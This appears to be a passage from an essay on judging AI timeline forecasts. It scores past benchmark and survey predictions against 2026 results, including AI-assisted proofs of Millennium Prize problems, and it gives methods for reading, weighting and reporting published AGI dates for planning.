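| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
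| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. The survey used fixed dates that had all passed by the time of the check, so the check was equally able to detect forecasts of progress that were too fast and too slow.

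While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of those on the leaderboard made their forecasts after this announcement. This gave them an advantage, because predicting a FrontierMath score of 40% within a year is less daring when the current score is 24% than when it is 2%.

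The participants also differed from ESPAI's. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of those who answered expected HLMI by 2030. People who expect fast progress tend to forecast well in a year of fast progress, so the survey can't show whether they would have anticipated a slowdown.

They did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion in annual revenue, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, which gave these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the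 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% each time.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Mathematics is the most striking case of a distant milestone that came early. In the 2016 ESPAI round, the median respondent expected AI to write a bestseller in 2046 and to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066. The 2023 round added solving a Millennium Prize Problem to the list. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. Their charts place the bestseller among the tasks due by about 2035, and the prize problem on the long-range chart with HLMI and the automation of surgeons.

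Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked experts about the same achievement, but counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI as well as those by AI alone. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth gave 95% or more and the lowest tenth gave 10% or less.

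In their explanations, panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and many thought the rest needed new concepts that current AI couldn't invent.

On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. An internal AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000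 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the solution in 88 hours.

On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. This is half of another prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, which nobody had done by late November.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

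Claude's recent failure to settle the Riemann hypothesis was a poor guide to how far away a proof was. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the hypothesis, found only a new partial result. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Specialists were astonished too. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. OpenAI had proved that weaker statement in October.

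LEAP's medians look bad, but events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If the panel's 10% was spread evenly through the end of 2027, about 4 percentage points of it fell in the first year. The experts who gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 did better than the median, and the bottom tenth, who gave 10% or less by 2040, did very badly.

The exact scores depend on whether a proof is enough or only a prize counts. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize. Several panelists had given low chances for 2027 and 2030 because of the wait.

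| LEAP's median forecast | Squared error if a proof is enough | Squared error if only a prize counts and none comes by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% by 2040 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The 2027 forecast is therefore either badly wrong or very accurate. The right-hand column is certain only for 2027, because the two-year wait means no prize can be awarded for the Riemann proof before late 2028. The institute hasn't yet decided whether Alpöge can receive one. Its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

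One LEAP panelist noted that the resolution criteria also require a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Whether Navier–Stokes meets that requirement is debatable. Commenters on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) pointed out that mathematicians already had a promising approach, and that OpenAI chose the problem because it had heard they were close. For Riemann, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a draft of more than 900 pages written without AI, but he says it is far from ready. Claude contributed enough to the Riemann proof that only a very strict judge would deny that it substantially assisted.

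A stricter question would still be open. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Only 17 forecasters answered, and their median date was December 2035. The Riemann proof would probably fail the first condition because Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach that worked. The Navier–Stokes proof might meet both conditions if a journal accepts it.

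### Does accuracy on near dates carry over?

These results help someone reading a date for HLMI only if people who do well on near, testable questions also do well on distant ones. There are reasons to expect some connection. Levermore cites evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, although he found nothing on whether it carries over from short periods to long ones. Errors on near and distant questions may also have a common cause. Someone who thought in 2022 that language models were improving slowly would have forecast too low a MATH score for 2025, and would probably have assumed the same slow pace when estimating a date for AGI.

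In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted the AI benchmarks less accurately than the domain experts did, and they also gave a later date for advanced AI. Hadshar reports that their median was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. The question defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and learn a difficult Atari game. If the same bias affected both sets of answers, 2060 is probably too late. But only nine domain experts answered the question, and their smaller errors about 2025 don't show that 2046 is right.

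The main evidence against a connection also comes from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A reader therefore can't settle the argument by listening only to the most accurate forecasters, since they disagree with one another as much as everyone else does. Nobody knows yet which of the long-term estimates are right, so short-term skill may still be useful over long periods.

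Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the questions for 2025. Both groups forecast the benchmarks equally well, so their records support a later date as much as they support 2030, although the AI Futures Project noted that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030.

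People who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median date for AGI of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much a benchmark shows about doing a real job, which better forecasts of benchmark scores can't resolve. A benchmark task usually has a clear goal and quick feedback, whereas a real project can involve millions of lines of code and several people working at once.

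HLMI also can't arrive until the slowest task is done. If mathematics comes 20 years early, the date of HLMI moves only if mathematics would have been the last task. ESPAI's long-range chart also included installing the wiring in a house, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't by itself bring that closer. The roboticist who answered 2098 because of dexterity could reasonably keep her date after reading all the news of autumn 2026.

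She would have to change it if the same methods sped up robotics. Yudkowsky thinks that any method that proved the Riemann hypothesis should work on any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself, which could then bring forward the dates for all the remaining tasks together. Understanding AI describes this as possible, but also takes seriously a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step and a machine can practise on millions of attempts without breaking anything, whereas a robot learning to rewire a house has neither advantage.

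Accuracy also falls as forecasts reach further ahead, even for the best forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The HLMI date in ESPAI's latest round was 18 years away, about 22 times as long as those 300 days.

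The tournament's next questions come due in 2030, and the results will show how well the same people forecast over eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which will hardly separate the two groups. We would learn more from questions with middling probabilities and dates five to ten years away. The organisers of the accountant test could ask when AI will pass on payroll alone, then on tax returns, then on the full set of jobs. The early results would show whether the people who were right about payroll were also right about tax returns, before anyone had to rely on their date for the whole test.

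## Reading and reporting a published date, step by step

Most people meet a survey date in a headline, years before anyone can score it. They can still learn a good deal about it from the original publication:

1. Find the exact wording of the milestone and any conditions attached to it.
2. Find the probability that goes with the year. If the source uses a word such as "likely", keep the word.
3. Find out who answered, how the organisers chose them, and when.
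4. Look for the spread, such as the years in which the group's probability reaches 20% and 80%.
5. Look for the date that the question produced under another wording.
6. Check how earlier forecasts by the same people, or on similar questions, turned out.

### Three dates from autumn 2026

In September 2026 AI Impacts published the ESPAI date of 2042 for HLMI. The State of AI Report (2026) followed on 8 October with its prediction "AGI 2027". On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave the AI Futures Project's new forecast, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The six steps give very different results for the three dates:

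| | HLMI by 2042 | "AGI 2027" | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisturbed | No definition | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI, assuming no deliberate slowdown |
| Probability | 50% | None | "Likely" |
| Who and when | 1,580 published researchers, December 2024 | The report's author, October 2026 | Six forecasters, November 2026 |
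| Spread | 2030 to 2073 for the middle 70% of years named in the 2023 round | None | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| Other wording | 2098 for every occupation | None | 35–65% before 2028 for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Record | Mixed on short-term tasks, far too late on mathematics | 33 of 69 earlier predictions right | In August, gave less than 4% to the speed-up it inferred in November |

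The 2042 date supports a claim about what published AI researchers, as a group, thought at the end of 2024. It doesn't support the claim that experts expect human work to end in 2042, because the question about occupations produced a date 56 years later.

The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, according to Portfolio.hu, and are now two years old. The respondents gave them almost two years before a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A reader can reasonably adjust the date for news like this, but it is unclear by how much. During 2025, forecasters on Metaculus made their AGI date two years later, so the first year after the survey didn't obviously point to faster progress.

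"AGI 2027" fails at the first step. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists it with eight other open predictions and gives the report's record since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate should not be read as the chance of AGI in 2027, because the earlier predictions were about matters as varied as a research breakthrough in China (a hit) and whether the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion (a miss, at about $165 billion).

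The old grades also show how much discretion a grader can have. In 2021 the report predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth as many parameters. The report counted this as a hit based on a model that scored 89.53%, against a record of 90.88%, and had about a fifth as many parameters. The report is due to grade "AGI 2027" in 2027, possibly before the year is over.

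A reader can conclude from this prediction only that the report's author thinks something worth calling AGI is close. The same list includes a prediction that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. That prediction is more useful to quote because someone could run the contest.

### A careful forecast from a small team

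The AI Futures Project defines its milestone clearly, but the definition depends on what a company would prefer. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers just to test that preference, so outsiders may disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

The forecast rests mainly on a report by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (about $2^{0.8}$). But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution would be from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

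Outsiders can't narrow that range. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. The speed-up was also measured on well-specified tests. Choosing which problem to work on is a large part of research and is harder to test.

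Small differences in an assumed growth rate can shift the result by a year or more. One of the team's methods, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced in August, starts from how much AI speeds up the work of programmers. If the speed-up is now $u_0$, the milestone needs $u^*$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

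Suppose the excess has to grow tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if each doubling takes four months and 20 months if each takes six. Counting from November 2026, the date is December 2027 in the first case and July 2028 in the second. A two-month difference in the doubling time, which forecasters have to estimate from noisy data, can therefore move the headline date from 2027 to 2028.

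AI Futures Project has changed its dates often. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish member of the team. Less than three months later, all six forecasters thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

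Forecasters who publish their revisions and reasons deserve more trust than those who quietly change their dates. But a forecast that has moved by years in both directions within twelve months may well move again. The team says that it published the November update quickly, that the modelling may contain errors, and that it could not reach strong conclusions about why its August model was wrong.

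The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the same evidence but ends up on the other side of 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below half, though "not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028 without any effort to slow down. So some people who follow AI research closely now think the chance for 2027 is about one in two. That is alarming, but it is weaker than the claim in the post's headline that the "intelligence explosion" looks set to happen in 2027.

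The 2027 date doesn't contradict ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI either. An AI could replace research staff without being able to rewire a house, but HLMI requires both.

### Giving a survey partial weight

A reader who trusts the ESPAI respondents somewhat, but not completely, can average their forecast with the elapsed-time baseline. At the time of the survey AI research was 68 years old, so the baseline gave HLMI an 18/86 chance, or 21%, of arriving by 2042. The survey gave 50%. If $w$ is the weight on the survey,

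$$P = 0.50\,w + 0.21\,(1-w).$$

Equal weights give about 35%. The table shows the results for other weights and repeats the calculation with Davidson's version of the baseline, in which the chance of success in the first year of research was 1 in 300.

| Weight on the survey | With the plain baseline | With Davidson's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 5% |
| 25% | 28% | 16% |
| 50% | 35% | 27% |
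| 75% | 43% | 39% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The weight is a judgement about how much the respondents know beyond the age of their field, and it can't be calculated. A reader might choose 75% because the respondents work with the technology every day, or 25% because few of them had thought hard about HLMI and earlier respondents' dates for mathematical proofs were badly wrong.

Working backwards from a decision is often easier. Suppose an official would begin a costly reform only if HLMI had at least a 40% chance of arriving by 2042. With the plain baseline, she would need to give the survey a weight of about two-thirds. With Davidson's baseline, she would need to give it 78%. If a 20% chance were enough, the plain baseline would justify the reform by itself, so she wouldn't have to decide how far to trust the survey.

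Doubt about the wording needs a separate adjustment. In 2023 the combined curve for FAOL reached 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051. The wait for FAOL has since fallen by a fifth, and if the whole curve shrank in proportion, the 2024 respondents gave FAOL about a 16% chance by 2042. A reader who has no idea which wording produces better answers could average this with the 50% for HLMI and get 33%. Averaging that with the plain baseline gives 27%.

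For FAOL by 2098, the weight makes almost no difference, because the survey gives 50% and the baseline gives 74/142, or 52%. A reader who wants a probability for 2098 therefore learns almost nothing from the survey that she couldn't have worked out from the age of the field, but this agreement doesn't confirm the survey's date.

The baseline is of little use for judging the AI Futures forecast. It gives any milestone about a 1 in 71 chance of being reached in the coming year, assuming the reader knows only how long people have been trying. Anyone who has read that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic knows much more. A better comparison is with the forecasts of other informed people, such as Mowshowitz.

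### When a model and a survey agree

Researchers also calculate arrival dates for AI with explicit models, using assumptions about, say, computing power or past rates of discovery. The model-based dates that Grace and colleagues list run from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Even the earliest is later than the HLMI date of 2047 from their 2023 survey, while the FAOL date of 2116 falls inside the range. A writer can therefore support the survey by citing the 2052 date beside 2047, or discredit it by choosing a model with a date after 3000.

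Readers of a model can see which assumption produces the date. Davidson's median year, for example, moves from 2395 to after 3000 if the assumed chance that AI research would have succeeded in its first year falls from 1 in 300 to less than about 1 in 900. Nobody can measure that chance, so a reader who finds 1 in 900 too pessimistic can reject the later date. She has no assumption to judge when a survey respondent writes "70 years" and gives no reasons.

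More recent models give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, as do prediction markets. Their review defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better, though individual forecasts use other definitions. That main definition is less demanding than HLMI, so a model date of 2035 and a survey date of 2042 could both be right.

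When several methods do give similar dates for the same milestone, their agreement is worth less if they share data or assumptions. Suppose that $k$ methods have equally large errors, and that the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. Averaging their dates then reduces the error only as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent methods would. For six methods with a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. The other 4.8 methods add confidence to the headline but almost no information.

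The AI Futures forecast also uses six methods, and most of their results fall in 2027. One method keeps only the runs of the team's own model that match METR's estimate. Another is a simplified version of the same model, and a third extends Anthropic's published graph of how much AI has automated its research. If recent progress at Anthropic proved to be a brief spurt, all three would give dates that are too early. The real correlation between the methods' errors is unknown, but it must be well above zero.

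Models can also depend on surveys, because modellers often fill gaps in their data with expert opinion. Before treating a second date as confirmation, a reader should ask whether the people who produced it would have reached the same date without seeing the first.

### Two points instead of one year

Writers who cite ESPAI tend to choose the earlier of its two dates, the one for HLMI. Tom Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint on the 2023 survey. Seven gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. If writers who use a single date were equally likely to choose either, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would be 1 in 64.

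This doesn't prove that they wanted an early date. They may have chosen HLMI because the paper's abstract gives it first, or because "every possible task" sounds closer to what people mean by human-level AI. But three of the six articles are about catastrophic or existential risk, and a nearer date makes that subject more urgent. A writer who wanted to reassure people about their jobs could quote only FAOL and be just as accurate.

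In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski advises writers to report two points on the survey's probability curve, not just the year in which the probability reaches 50%. For his pooled version of the 2023 data, a writer would say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. He would also accept rounding these years to 2050 and 2100, since this loses nothing of value.

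Reporting two points on the distribution makes it much harder to mistake the median for a fixed date. It also shows that the group gave a one-in-five chance to an arrival before 2048, which readers can't tell from the median of 2073 alone. But his shortest version, that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", leaves out that chance. The group put a 40% chance outside those years, and a hurried reader could take 2048 as the earliest possible date.

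The two points also inherit every choice behind the curve. The original HLMI curve from the same survey reached 20% in 2031, 17 years before Adamczewski's. A careful writer would therefore say which question and which method the years come from. For the latest round, an honest short report might read:

> In December 2024, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences gave, as a group, a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisturbed. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. The organisers don't know why the two dates differ so much. About one in ten of the people they invited replied.

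A newspaper could cut the last sentence if it had to, but without the sentence about occupations, its readers couldn't tell how heavily the date depends on the question.

### Planning for a range of dates

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask instead "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, even if they think it unlikely. Similarly, an agency could write one plan for AGI in 2028 and another for AGI in 2060, then look for measures that help in both cases.

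They also recommend choosing triggers in advance. For example, an agency should revise any plan that assumes a late date if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it has largely automated more than half of AI research. Forecasters could help by answering conditional questions, such as how much later AGI would arrive if governments limited the largest training runs. An official would find those answers more useful than a single year, because she could see what her decision might change.

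Planners who follow this advice still need probabilities, because a ministry can write plans for ten scenarios but can't pay to prepare for all of them. If a measure costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ should HLMI arrive by 2042, it is worth the money only when the chance of arrival by then is above $C/L$. Cheap measures pass this test at almost any plausible probability, so planners can ignore the arguments about dates. For expensive measures, the difference between 21% and 50% may determine whether they are worth funding.

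Triggers can also come too late. The review suggests that governments can adjust workforce policy as they see jobs disappear, but training nurses and setting up the colleges to train them both take years. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they describe may not be finished in time.

Some of the triggers depend on information that governments don't have. The companies can best measure how much of their research AI has automated, but the review warns that they may be reluctant to share the figures. METR visited Anthropic, but Mother Jones points out that companies still largely control such evaluators' access, and the public can't see the evidence that METR found most important. An agency that adopts the trigger about AI research would need a right to the data, or it might not learn that the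 trigger had been met until a company chose to announce it.

Planning around an early date is also risky. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that would take too long if the crucial events happen in 2027, but also any plan that assumes they will happen then and has no fallback. A retraining scheme that opens a few courses now and expands when employers start to cut jobs could cope with either outcome, but one that spends its whole budget by the end of 2027 would have nothing left for people who lose their jobs in 2035.
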